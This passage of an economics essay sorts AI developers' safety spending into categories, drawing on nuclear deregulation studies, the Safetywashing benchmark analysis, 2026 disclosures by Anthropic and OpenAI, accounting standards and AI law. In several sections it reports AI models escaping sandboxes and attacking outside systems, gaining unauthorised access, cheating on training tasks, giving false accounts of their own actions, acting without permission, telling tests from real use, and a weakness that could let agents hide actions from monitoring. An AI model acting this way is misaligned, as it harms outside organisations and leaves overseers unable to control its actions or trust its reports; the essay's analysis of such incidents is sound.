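A change in American electricity markets tested some of these fears. Until the late 1990s, nuclear plants belonged to utilities whose prices the government regulated. Over the next few years, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies, which had to sell their power at fluctuating market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

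Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in safety at the reactors that changed owners with changes at those that stayed with utilities, using the same difference-in-differences design as the study of English hospitals. Hausman also allowed for differences between plants, such as technology and size.

She could not measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, so she used records of smaller problems, including fires, unplanned power changes that indicated a malfunction, serious enforcement actions by the regulator and workers' exposure to radiation. Safety improved on these measures at the reactors that changed owners, though the estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. The improvement is surprising because the reactors were also producing more electricity, which might have exposed them to more accidents.

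Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined the effect of deregulation on emergency shutdowns after correcting what they considered problems with the data and methods. The effect became much smaller, and was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) answered their criticisms in a short *Comment*. The evidence that deregulation improved safety is therefore fairly weak, but Lei and Tsai did not find that it made safety worse.

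The sales exposed reactor owners to more competition in selling electricity, but they also concentrated ownership of the reactors. Davis and Wolfram point out in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* that most utilities had owned only one or two reactors, while after the sales the three largest companies controlled more than a third of American nuclear capacity. If safety did improve, it may have been because these companies had more experience running reactors. The results therefore cannot show what a breakup would do.

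### Why safe plants run more

Hausman (2014), in a London School of Economics blog article, suggests that the new owners were careful because shutdowns were expensive. A nuclear plant costs much less to run than competing coal and gas plants, so it earns a large operating profit whenever it runs. Suppose a plant earns $1 million a day above its running costs, and a safety problem would close it for 60 days. Maintenance that cuts the yearly chance of such a closure from 5 to 3 percent is worth $1.2 million a year to the owner. A regulated utility had less to gain if its prices were set to cover its costs anyway.

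By this account, the owners were practising prudential risk control. They wanted to avoid losing sales, and the people living nearby benefited too. Hausman notes that an owner might skip some repairs at a plant about to close, because there would be few future profits to protect.

Safety and output would rise together in AI if an unsafe model earned its developer less money. Criminals who tampered with a model might force the developer to take it offline for weeks, so good security would protect sales. A developer would also lose business if its agent deleted customers' files. In both cases, the developer has a reason to prevent the problem even if it doesn't care about outsiders.

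Misuse is different, because a developer that blocks a scammer loses a paying customer. Delaying a release also reduces output. Hausman's explanation therefore applies to AI only where a dangerous model would stop working, lose customers or face a shutdown order.

### Turning outsiders' losses into the firm's own

A defender of the original three categories can reply that governments and the public can penalise a developer for the harm it causes. If they do, preventing that harm becomes prudential risk control. Liability, regulation and public anger can all have this effect, but only under demanding conditions.

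For liability to work, victims must be able to trace the harm to the developer and win in court, the damages must cover the full harm, and the developer must have the money to pay. Shortfalls at each stage multiply, so if victims win half of their cases, courts award damages worth 80 percent of the harm, and the developer can pay 60 percent of what it owes, the developer bears only 24 percent of the harm. In the example with five possible safeguards, the developer would still buy only two.

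If liability does reach the developer, the no-gambling condition from banking also covers outsiders' losses. In the earlier example, the owners of a bank with a franchise value of 60 gained 8 by gambling and expected to lose only 6. If failure also cost them 20 in damages, their expected loss would rise to 8, just enough to deter them. But this works only if they pay the 20 from assets they would otherwise have kept. A judgment-proof developer, whose only valuable asset is its future profits, has no such assets, so liability adds nothing to its expected loss.

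Nuclear law shows how a limit on liability can weaken this incentive. In the 1980s the Price-Anderson Act required American plants to maintain about $660 million of cover for accidents, according to *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987). If operators owed nothing beyond that amount, they would pay for only 1 percent of the damage from a $66 billion accident. Since 1975 operators have also had to share the cost of one another's major accidents, which gives each a reason to care about the others' safety. But Three Mile Island happened only four years later, and Trout doubts that shared liability is enough to make AI developers cooperate.

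A regulator can do more than a court because it can act before anyone is hurt. To give a firm enough reason to protect outsiders, the regulator must be able to detect dangerous practices and impose a penalty larger than what the firm saves by being careless. Hausman thinks the improvement she found depended heavily on a regulator that could shut down unsafe plants. The nuclear industry's own inspectors relied on the same power. Trout describes how they forced out two top executives of a plant's owner by leaking damaging information to the regulator, which could revoke the company's licence.

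AI may be harder to inspect. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. A developer that feared losing its licence would have a strong reason to pass the tests, but less reason to look for dangers the tests missed.

Public anger can hurt a careless company without a court or an inspector, but only if people notice the harm and blame the right company. They would notice a disaster but might miss thousands of small scams. Bengio and colleagues find that systematic data on how common and how serious such crimes are remain limited. After a disaster, people might blame the whole industry. If ten developers shared the resulting losses equally, the careless one would bear only a tenth.

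## Sorting the main safety activities

One safeguard can belong to several economic categories, like the image filter that protects both its developer and the people in the pictures. The name of an activity is therefore a poor guide to its category, and four tests work better:

1. Whose loss does the spending avoid? If the loss would fall on the firm, the spending is prudential risk control. If it would fall on outsiders, the spending is harm abatement.
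2. Who can observe the spending or its effect, and when? Customers, insurers, courts and regulators can respond only to what they can see, and a late response is a weaker incentive.
3. Can others reuse the result at no cost? If they can, the developer has bought knowledge, and the spending is research.
4. Would buyers pay for it? If they would, it is product quality, whoever else it protects.

The second test doesn't select a category, but it affects how well any incentive works. The observers don't have to be customers. Amodei says that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that rivals took more interest in the practice once a few recruits told them this. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a post on the blog thezvi, supports this mechanism but points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices. Rivals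 may then overestimate how much recruits care. Even so, competition for researchers could support some spending that no customer would notice.

| Activity | Whose loss it avoids | Who can observe it, and when | Can others reuse it free? | Would buyers pay? | Closest category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Customers, the firm and outsiders | Customers notice common errors in use, but rarely notice uncommon ones | The method, if published | Yes for reliability, often no for refusals | Quality and harm abatement |
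| Pre-release evaluation | Anyone a flaw would have hurt | The developer at once, others if it publishes the results or admits inspectors | New tests yes, routine results no | Only if they trust the results | Research if the test is new, otherwise inspection |
| Misuse filters and monitoring | Mostly outsiders, some customers | Blocked users at once, but failures can stay hidden for months | Some designs and case studies | Mostly no | Harm abatement |
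| Security | The firm, customers and outsiders | The developer in part, the public after a breach | Mostly no | Yes for protecting their own data | Risk control and harm abatement |
| Alignment and interpretability research | Anyone whom future models affect | Readers when it appears, users perhaps years later | Yes, if published | Only if it improves the product | Research |
| Delaying or pausing | Depends on the reason | The public sees a late release, but only the developer knows how it used the time | Sometimes, if the developer shares what it learned | Not for the delay itself | No good match |

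### Safety training and capability

One training process can make a model both more useful and less harmful. Anthropic, for example, uses written principles to shape Claude to be "helpful, honest, and harmless". Like a sheep farmer trying to split the cost of feed between wool and meat, a developer would struggle to split the cost of such training between usefulness and safety.

The division matters only when sales alone wouldn't justify the cost. Suppose a training run costs $10 million and prevents $5 million of harm to outsiders. If it also brings in $12 million of extra profit before that cost, the developer will pay for it even if it ignores outsiders. If it brings in only $7 million, the run is worthwhile for society, but the developer won't pay for it unless it would otherwise bear at least $3 million of the harm itself.

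In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues measured how closely models' safety scores followed their capabilities. They took 26 chat models' scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varied most between models. This combination accounted for about 71 percent of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score.

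They then compared the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety benchmark, where a higher score always means safer behaviour. The correlation is 100 percent if the two rankings are identical, zero if they are unrelated and negative if more capable models tend to score lower on safety.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
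| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people prefer in conversation | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | It avoids harm and power-seeking in text adventures | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another, so ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench measured capability about as well as the capability tests did. Ren and colleagues call presenting capability gains as safety progress "safetywashing". They criticise Google DeepMind for reporting part of a bias benchmark as a safety result. The benchmark's creators had included that part only for comparison, and its correlation with capability was 76.8 percent.

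The choice of formula could matter as much as the choice of benchmark. Two common formulas measure how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Among chat models, one had a correlation of 95.5 percent with accuracy and the other 20.1 percent.

A high correlation suggests that developers would have raised the score simply by competing to sell more capable models. If so, much of the spending on raising it is product development labeled as safety work. Sycophancy showed the opposite pattern, so developers that wanted less of it had to work on it separately. But the correlations don't measure what buyers would pay for, and they come from models that are now old, some of which were very small even by 2024 standards.

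Ren and colleagues recommended reporting how strongly each new safety benchmark correlates with capability. Another way to separate safety from capability is to compare the same model before and after safety training, as Chen and colleagues did in 2026. Model size could not explain the improvement they found, because the size did not change.

Safety sometimes improves along with capability and sometimes worsens, as two recent OpenAI models show. OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as highly intelligent and well aligned, and said that it made fewer misleading claims about its own abilities, according to Стандарт's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*. Its planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, wrote better and managed long tasks with less help, but in tests it gave false accounts of its own actions more often than the previous version, according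 to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report.

Ordinary training tasks may be one cause of such problems. In reinforcement learning, a model practises on tasks and receives a reward for success, and if a task is badly built, the model can earn the reward by cheating. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 such tasks from real training runs. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems to get a higher score. The same model did not misbehave as much before this training.

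Customers don't want a programming assistant that cheats, so they would pay for better training tasks. Outsiders would benefit too if the assistant were less willing to attack their computers.

### When evaluation is research

Designing a test produces knowledge that others can use, but running an established test on a new model is inspection, like checking a batch of tyres before it leaves the factory. The results apply to that one model and lose most of their value when the developer replaces it.

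Anthropic advises outside organisations that test its models to check before every evaluation that the sandbox, an isolated computing environment, has no unintended connection to the internet. It also recommends confirming that each task can be solved, since models often look for other ways to succeed when a task is impossible. Any tester can use this advice for free, but each must pay to carry out the checks.

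Inspection methods can also become outdated as models improve. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic's clearest evaluations no longer measure gains in capability because the models have reached the top of the scale. The developer then has to design harder tests, so spending that had become routine goes to research again.

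The value of inspection depends on what the developer does with a bad result. Suppose a test costs 1 and has a 10 percent chance of finding a flaw that would otherwise cause a loss of 50. If the developer would withhold the flawed model, the test prevents an expected loss of 5. If it would release the model anyway, the test prevents no loss and may give future plaintiffs useful evidence.

An evaluation can itself endanger outsiders. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside tester had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. That month, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran one challenge 122 times on several models and deliberately gave them internet access. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) reports that a model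 acted against real targets in ten of those runs. Better sandboxes for such tests are harm abatement, even though the tests are meant to find risks in the product.

Outside reviewers can make evaluation easier to observe, but only partly. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot earlier in 2026. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have let AI agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses in its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

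Alignment and interpretability research is easier to sort, because others can use whatever the developer publishes. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had published safety work so that others could benefit. Anthropic has also used OpenAI's published work, basing some of the simulations in its cheating experiment on details that OpenAI had released about an attack by its own models.

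### Filters that fail unseen

Filters that stop a model from helping to build biological weapons mainly protect outsiders, but they can also block harmless questions from biologists. Anthropic retrained the biology filter on its Claude Fable 5 model to block far fewer of these questions. The Next Web describes a change to the biology safeguards on one of Anthropic's public models as a loosening. Reducing false alarms improves the product, so part of a filter's budget can be spending on product quality.

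Anthropic disclosed in an August 2026 risk report that its biological filters had not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, often inadequately. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the filters and the record of what they would have caught.

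Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 examine everything the contractors and its own staff had typed on the platforms during the gap. Of the 1,197 conversations it marked as high risk, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate attempts to test the model's defences, and 62 remained. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 of the deliberate tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations contained information that could be used harmlessly or harmfully.

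Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. But it now thinks other faults of this kind are more likely to exist than it did before. It raised its assessment of the risk that its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low".

Customers could not have punished Anthropic for this failure while it lasted, because even Anthropic did not know about it. In Shapiro's model of reputation, the prospect of losing future sales deters sellers from cheating. That prospect cannot make a developer fix a fault it hasn't found, though it might encourage the developer to look harder. It might also discourage the developer from disclosing what it finds.

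Filters can also separate two versions of one product. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 have identical weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, but Fable 5 has broader filters. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only by invitation, and some organisations use it to find weaknesses in their own software. A model without cybersecurity filters is the better product for them, so Anthropic relies on choosing its customers carefully to reduce the danger to everyone else.

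Monitoring can also protect the customer. Anthropic plans to keep customers' data for 30 days on its most capable models, because some attacks become visible only across many requests. Anthropic has already caught criminals who had taken over a customer's account and were using it against that customer. Some customers will value this protection, but others chose Anthropic on the condition that it kept no data.

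Monitoring costs a company revenue when it catches paying customers who break the rules. In its prospectus, Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules or commercial terms, according to The Indian Express (2026). The same share of its revenue for the first half of the year would be about $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion. Not all of these customers were dangerous, but losing their business is a cost of enforcement that would not appear in a safety team's budget.

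Some of what monitoring finds is useful to other developers. Anthropic (2026) published case studies of groups that misused Claude between December 2025 and August 2026, and other developers can use them to recognise similar behaviour. Publishing the case studies adds little to the cost of monitoring and could protect people whom Anthropic's own filters would not.

### Security in both directions

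Security used to mean mainly keeping thieves out, but developers now also have to contain their own models. A thief who copied a model's weights could sell cheap access to the model, which would hurt the developer, or run it without filters, which could hurt anyone. Anthropic set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, which makes it harder for thieves to remove the weights and for models to reach other companies' systems.

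Anthropic also reduced the number of people and programs with permanent access to systems that hold model weights or customer data. Anthropic benefits if this protects its weights, and customers would pay for it if it protects their data, so an accountant could reasonably list the work under either risk control or product quality.

The firm's interests and the public's can still differ. Anthropic's protections for its model weights are meant to stop criminals, political hackers and corporate spies. They aren't meant to stop sophisticated insiders or states with previously unknown methods of attack, and Anthropic says no leading developer can currently stop such attackers. A corporate spy might take customers from Anthropic, while a hostile state might use the model for attacks without selling it. A developer concerned only with its own interests would worry more about the spy. But the protections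 may leave out the other attackers mainly because stopping them is technically difficult, so the omission is weak evidence about incentives.

Much of what a company gives up for security is other work its employees could have done. Starting in April 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also moved temporarily from model training to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work.

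### What the delays of 2026 cost

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) treats slowing capability growth as a step beyond investing in risk prevention. Developers took this step several times in 2026, for different reasons and lengths of time.

In July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, according to Стандарт. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources to safety.

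In September, another OpenAI model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments so that it could fix the weaknesses they found. The agents also found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, and corrected versions are now available. The pause may therefore have protected companies with no connection to OpenAI.

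OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*. The model had also started tasks without permission and tried to use outside services when this might not have been safe. OpenAI plans to train new models from the same base, so it has not lost everything it spent.

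Anthropic's delays began in February 2026, when it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model was learning to cheat. In April, it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of the tasks. After the July incidents, it paused higher-risk training tasks for several weeks, and some were still awaiting staff review at the end of August before they could resume.

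Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed the initial training of a new model by more than a month to protect the model's weights from theft, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. The company warned investors that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced a delay of at least six weeks in November, which may concern the same model. Training would start in January, or later if safety had not improved enough. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Anthropic also introduced an experimental 14-day wait before it uses a new model to research the capabilities of the next one.

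The cost of a six-week delay depends on what rivals do. Suppose a new model would earn an extra $50 million in profit a week for 30 weeks, or $1.5 billion in total, until a rival released a better one. If the rival keeps to its schedule, the delayed model earns the extra profit for only 24 weeks, and the developer loses $300 million. If the rival also delays by six weeks, the developer still earns the full $1.5 billion, but six weeks later. At 10 percent annual interest, that wait costs about $17 million.

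A monopolist's costs would be closer to the lower figure, as would those of developers that agreed to pause together. Market concentration therefore reduces the cost of delay, though it might not reduce the cost of filters or training. But a monopolist could also delay improvements because it has no rivals, and the public might struggle to tell this from caution.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced the November delay, less than two weeks after the company listed on the stock market, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Shares can rise for many reasons in one day, so this is weak evidence that investors valued the delay, but it suggests they didn't expect the delay to do great damage.

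### Capital buffer, recall or repair

A developer's pause is closer to a cost of prevention than to bank capital. A bank's owners keep their capital if nothing goes wrong, whereas the developer cannot recover the lost weeks. The pause may make an accident less likely, but it absorbs no losses if one happens.

A developer's lead over its rivals is more like the capital a bank holds to absorb bad loans. Amodei says that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A developer with a three-month lead could pause for six weeks and still be ahead, but one with a one-month lead would fall about two weeks behind. If competition shortens leads, developers may have less room to pause when they find a problem.

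Some delays do resemble product recalls, such as OpenAI's 2025 withdrawal of a GPT-4o update that flattered users. In June 2026, Anthropic models went offline after the government flagged them as dangerous because of a flaw. Anthropic called the weaknesses minor, and dozens of security executives signed a letter describing the capability in question as normal for a model that writes secure code, according to Fortune (2026). Taking the models offline removed a danger, but it also stopped companies from using them to find flaws in their own software.

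When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it acted more like a factory that rejects a batch at the final inspection and reuses the metal than one that issues a recall, because the public had never had the model. The training pauses were more like closing a nuclear plant for repairs, where the owner loses output during the repairs but may avoid a longer closure later.

The reason for a repair determines its category. Anthropic's delay to protect its weights was largely prudential, while OpenAI's pauses also protected outsiders from its agents. Pausing for repairs does not by itself benefit a developer. If staff just wait six weeks for a date to pass, the danger may be the same when training resumes, except that people elsewhere will have had more time to prepare.

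### A mixed budget

Most activities pass more than one test, so dividing any safety budget requires judgement. For example, the 150 engineers whom Anthropic moved in April worked on security, which is mostly prudential, and on reliability, which customers pay for. Small differences in how an analyst divides such work can change a forecast.

In an invented example, a developer spends 100 on safety, and an analyst assigns 40 to prudential risk control, 35 to quality and 25 to research. A merger is expected to raise prudential spending by 10 percent, and to reduce quality spending by 5 percent and research spending by 8 percent. A second analyst accepts these percentages but thinks 10 of the 40 assigned to prudential risk control belongs under quality.

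| Category | Response to the merger | First analyst's budget | Change | Second analyst's budget | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prudential risk control | +10% | 40 | +4 | 30 | +3 |
| Product quality | −5% | 35 | −1.75 | 45 | −2.25 |
| Research | −8% | 25 | −2 | 25 | −2 |
| Total | | 100 | +0.25 | 100 | −1.25 |

The first analyst would tell a regulator that the merger slightly increases safety spending, and the second would say that the merger reduces it. Each unit moved from prudential to quality lowers the forecast by 0.15, so moving less than 2 of the 100 units would turn the first analyst's increase into a decrease. An error in the responses could matter just as much, since that increase would disappear if research fell by 9 percent instead of 8.

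Neither budget includes harm abatement. If 10 of the first analyst's prudential spending actually went to filters that protect outsiders, and the merger didn't affect that spending, the total would fall by 0.75.

Total safety spending can also rise while the public becomes less safe. The first analyst forecasts that the merger will increase prudential spending by 4 and reduce research by 2. If the extra money protects the developer's weights from corporate spies, and the lost research would have found a way to detect deceptive models, the merger could leave the public worse off.

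## How accounts, statistics and laws classify safety spending

To replace that invented budget with a real one, an analyst would start with what developers publish. Anthropic has published more than most, partly because it had to file a prospectus before its stock was listed in November 2026. But no total for safety spending has emerged from the filing, and the only proportion Anthropic has released is safety's share of its research computing in a single week.

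### What the prospectus reveals

In a draft prospectus that Reuters reviewed in September, Anthropic called safety work "resource-intensive" and its returns unclear, but gave no figure, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Either research or harm abatement could have unclear returns, so the description does little to classify the work.

Anthropic filed the prospectus publicly on October 26 and updated its accounts on November 2. Press accounts of these versions include no safety total either. The company's operating expenses from January to September were $34.5 billion, including $18.8 billion for computing and infrastructure, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). Anthropic uses computing power both to develop models and to run them for customers, so the $18.8 billion probably includes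 computing for safety training, evaluations, experiments and misuse filters. The pay of safety researchers and security engineers is presumably part of the other $15.7 billion.

Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expenses rose by 329 percent from the same period of 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Safety spending may have risen at a different rate.

Some safety costs would be hard to find even in much more detailed accounts. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that it may have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense". Retraining a faulty model would probably look like any other training. The revenue Anthropic gave up when it delayed a training run is not an expense. On the day Anthropic listed its shares, Amodei said the company would have to direct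 its talent towards checking its systems "even more so than it has already", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. An engineer who moves from product development to safety earns the same salary, so total staff costs would not change.

In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that Anthropic devotes 69,800 words, about 30 percent of its prospectus, to risks but describes harms to the public only as possible costs to itself. Read on its own, the prospectus makes nearly all safety work look like prudential risk control. But a prospectus is written to tell investors what they could lose, so it is weak evidence of why Anthropic spends money on safety. Chakravorti wants the company to file a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about harms to the public.

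Another possible motive comes from Anthropic's legal form as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against those of other people whom its conduct affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives its purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Its directors could therefore justify some spending to reduce harm even if it would never pay for itself. The blog thezvi argues, from a close reading of the prospectus, that Anthropic plays down its willingness to bear real costs for safety because it wants to sound like a normal company. If so, investors may underestimate what it spends on safety.

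### Six percent of research computing

On September 17, 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed three measures that AI companies could publish regularly: how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. Soni reported for Reuters, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, that about 6 percent of the computing power used for AI research went to safety in a sample week in July.

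News reports differ on what a related figure, 12 percent, measures. Soni's Reuters report and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) describe it as safety's share of the research that AI itself carried out. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as the share of all research computing that went to AI-driven research, in which case it would not measure safety. The Reuters version is more likely to be right because several outlets give it independently of EconoTimes, which is a weaker source.

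Ghaffary describes the work differently in a Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, writing that 6 to 12 percent of computing resources went to "safety monitoring". An analyst who relied on it could therefore classify the whole amount as harm abatement instead of research.

The 6 percent is a cautious estimate, because Anthropic counted computing power that served safety and capability equally as capability work. How much this rule lowers the estimate depends on how much work serves both. If 6 of every 100 units of research computing served mainly safety, 20 served both equally and 74 served mainly capability, Anthropic's rule would give a safety share of 6 percent. Splitting the joint work equally would give 16 percent, and counting all of it as safety would give 26 percent. Anthropic's rule at least avoids the "safetywashing" that Ren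 and colleagues criticised.

Anthropic also acknowledges that computing power is an imperfect measure, since some safety research depends more on people. A team that spent a month reading and discussing transcripts might use almost no computing power. The 150 product engineers who moved to security, reliability and privacy work from April would also barely affect the figure.

Multiplying Anthropic's computing bill by 6 percent also doesn't give its safety budget. If research accounted for half of the $18.8 billion, and the July week was typical, safety research would have used about $560 million of computing power in nine months. If research accounted for a quarter, the figure would be about $280 million. The estimate is further complicated because equal amounts of computing can have very different costs. Anthropic spent $5 billion in the third quarter on short-term computing capacity, which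 costs much more than capacity under its longer agreements.

Misuse filters would add to this. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a hypothetical company that uses 64 percent of its computing power for capabilities research, 4 percent for other research and 4 percent for filters that check for misuse. The other research is about 6 percent of all research, similar to Anthropic's safety share. Including the filters would double the amount from 4 to 8 percent of the company's computing power.

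The safety share can also rise without any new safety work. If a developer uses 94 units for capability research and 6 for safety, then pauses 50 units of capability research, the safety share rises from 6 to 12 percent. This matters for 2026 figures because Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some training that year. The share in a single week in July could be unusually high or low.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not appear to have published a comparable figure. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how the research organisation estimates, from outside, the computing power that five leading developers use for research and for running models. The estimates do not separate safety from other uses in either category.

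### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on "superalignment", the problem of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. It pledged the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received the promised share.

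Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, the share would have shrunk as the company grew. If it had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, the pledge would have covered 20 units, spread over four years. Those 20 units would be 2 percent of the total if the company later had 1,000. The pledge also isn't comparable to Anthropic's 6 percent, because the pledge is a share of computing power secured by a certain date and the 6 percent is a share of research computing in one week.

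### The official line between research and routine work

Governments need a common definition of research to compare how much their countries do. Most use the one in the *Frascati Manual*, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) last updated in 2015. Under the manual, an activity counts as research and development only if it is novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible.

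The table applies these criteria to a new test for whether a model hides dangerous abilities, and to the hundredth run of that test, on a model that customers already use.

| Criterion | Designing the new test | Running it for the hundredth time |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | Yes, if nobody could measure this before | No, the method is familiar |
| Creative | Yes, researchers have to invent the tasks | No, staff follow a procedure |
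| Uncertain | Yes, the test may turn out not to work | Barely, only the score is unknown |
| Systematic | Yes, if the team plans and records its work | Yes |
| Transferable or reproducible | Yes, others could use the method | The score is reproducible, but applies to one model |

The new test counts as research, but running it for the hundredth time does not. The manual also classifies clinical trials partly by timing, though doctors may do much the same work before and after a drug is approved, giving it to patients and recording side effects. The first three phases, which take place before approval, can count as research and development. Phase 4 trials, which continue after approval, count only if they lead to a further scientific or technological advance.

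A phase 3 trial uses well-established methods but counts as research because patients' outcomes could still change the decision about the drug. By analogy, the hundredth run of a test might count as research if the model were still in development. A developer that retrained its model whenever it failed the test could make this argument for its evaluations. Repeating the test on a finished model to reassure customers would be harder to defend.

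ASC 730, the US accounting standard for research and development, makes a similar distinction. It defines research as a planned search for new knowledge that may help to create or significantly improve a product or process, and development as turning such knowledge into a plan or design. It counts testing prototypes before production as research and development, but excludes quality control during commercial production, including routine testing. Designing the new evaluation would normally qualify. Running it for the hundredth time would qualify if it helped engineers finish a new model, but not if it was a weekly check on a model already in use.

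This line is hard to apply to AI. A drug's formula stays the same after approval, but developers often keep changing a model after they release it, so it isn't obvious when development ends. Neither definition quite matches the economic question of whether others can reuse the result for free. Rivals learn almost nothing from the hundredth run, whether it happens before or after a release, but monitoring a released model may reveal a new kind of attack that every developer should know about.

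A company could therefore report its research and development spending correctly while including a lot of inspection and leaving out the cost of some useful discoveries. ASC 730 requires companies to disclose the total they charge to research and development, but not how much of it concerns safety. Some governments also give tax relief for research, which gives companies a reason to describe borderline work as research.

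### Categories in AI law

Lawmakers classify safety work when they decide what developers must do. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, treats some uses of AI as high-risk, such as ranking job applicants. Its rules for high-risk systems follow European product-safety law, which also covers toys and lifts. Before selling such a system, the provider must manage its risks, meet standards of accuracy and robustness, and show that the system complies with the law.

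Product-safety law covers more than product quality in the economic sense. When an employer buys hiring software, an error may hurt an applicant who has no say in the purchase, and the employer might not notice that the software rejected a good candidate. Spending to prevent such errors is largely harm abatement. A regulator who took "product" safety to mean product quality might wrongly expect competition for employers' business to protect applicants.

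The AI Act has separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models, which it presumes to carry "systemic risk" if their training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must evaluate these models, try to reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The term "systemic risk" comes from financial regulation, where it usually means that one bank's failure could spread to others. In the Act, it includes large-scale harm to public health, safety or society, even if every AI company stays in business. The Act doesn't require developers to hold capital, as banks must. Most of the spending it requires would reduce harm to outsiders, though security also protects the developer's property.

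American measures rely more on checking. Illinois's SB 315 requires audits. In September 2026, six technology companies signed a non-binding White House accord that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Public companies already use all three to prevent errors and fraud in their accounts. An auditor could confirm that a developer had followed its own safety procedures even if the procedures were poor. The developer might record the auditor's fee as an administrative cost rather than as safety spending.

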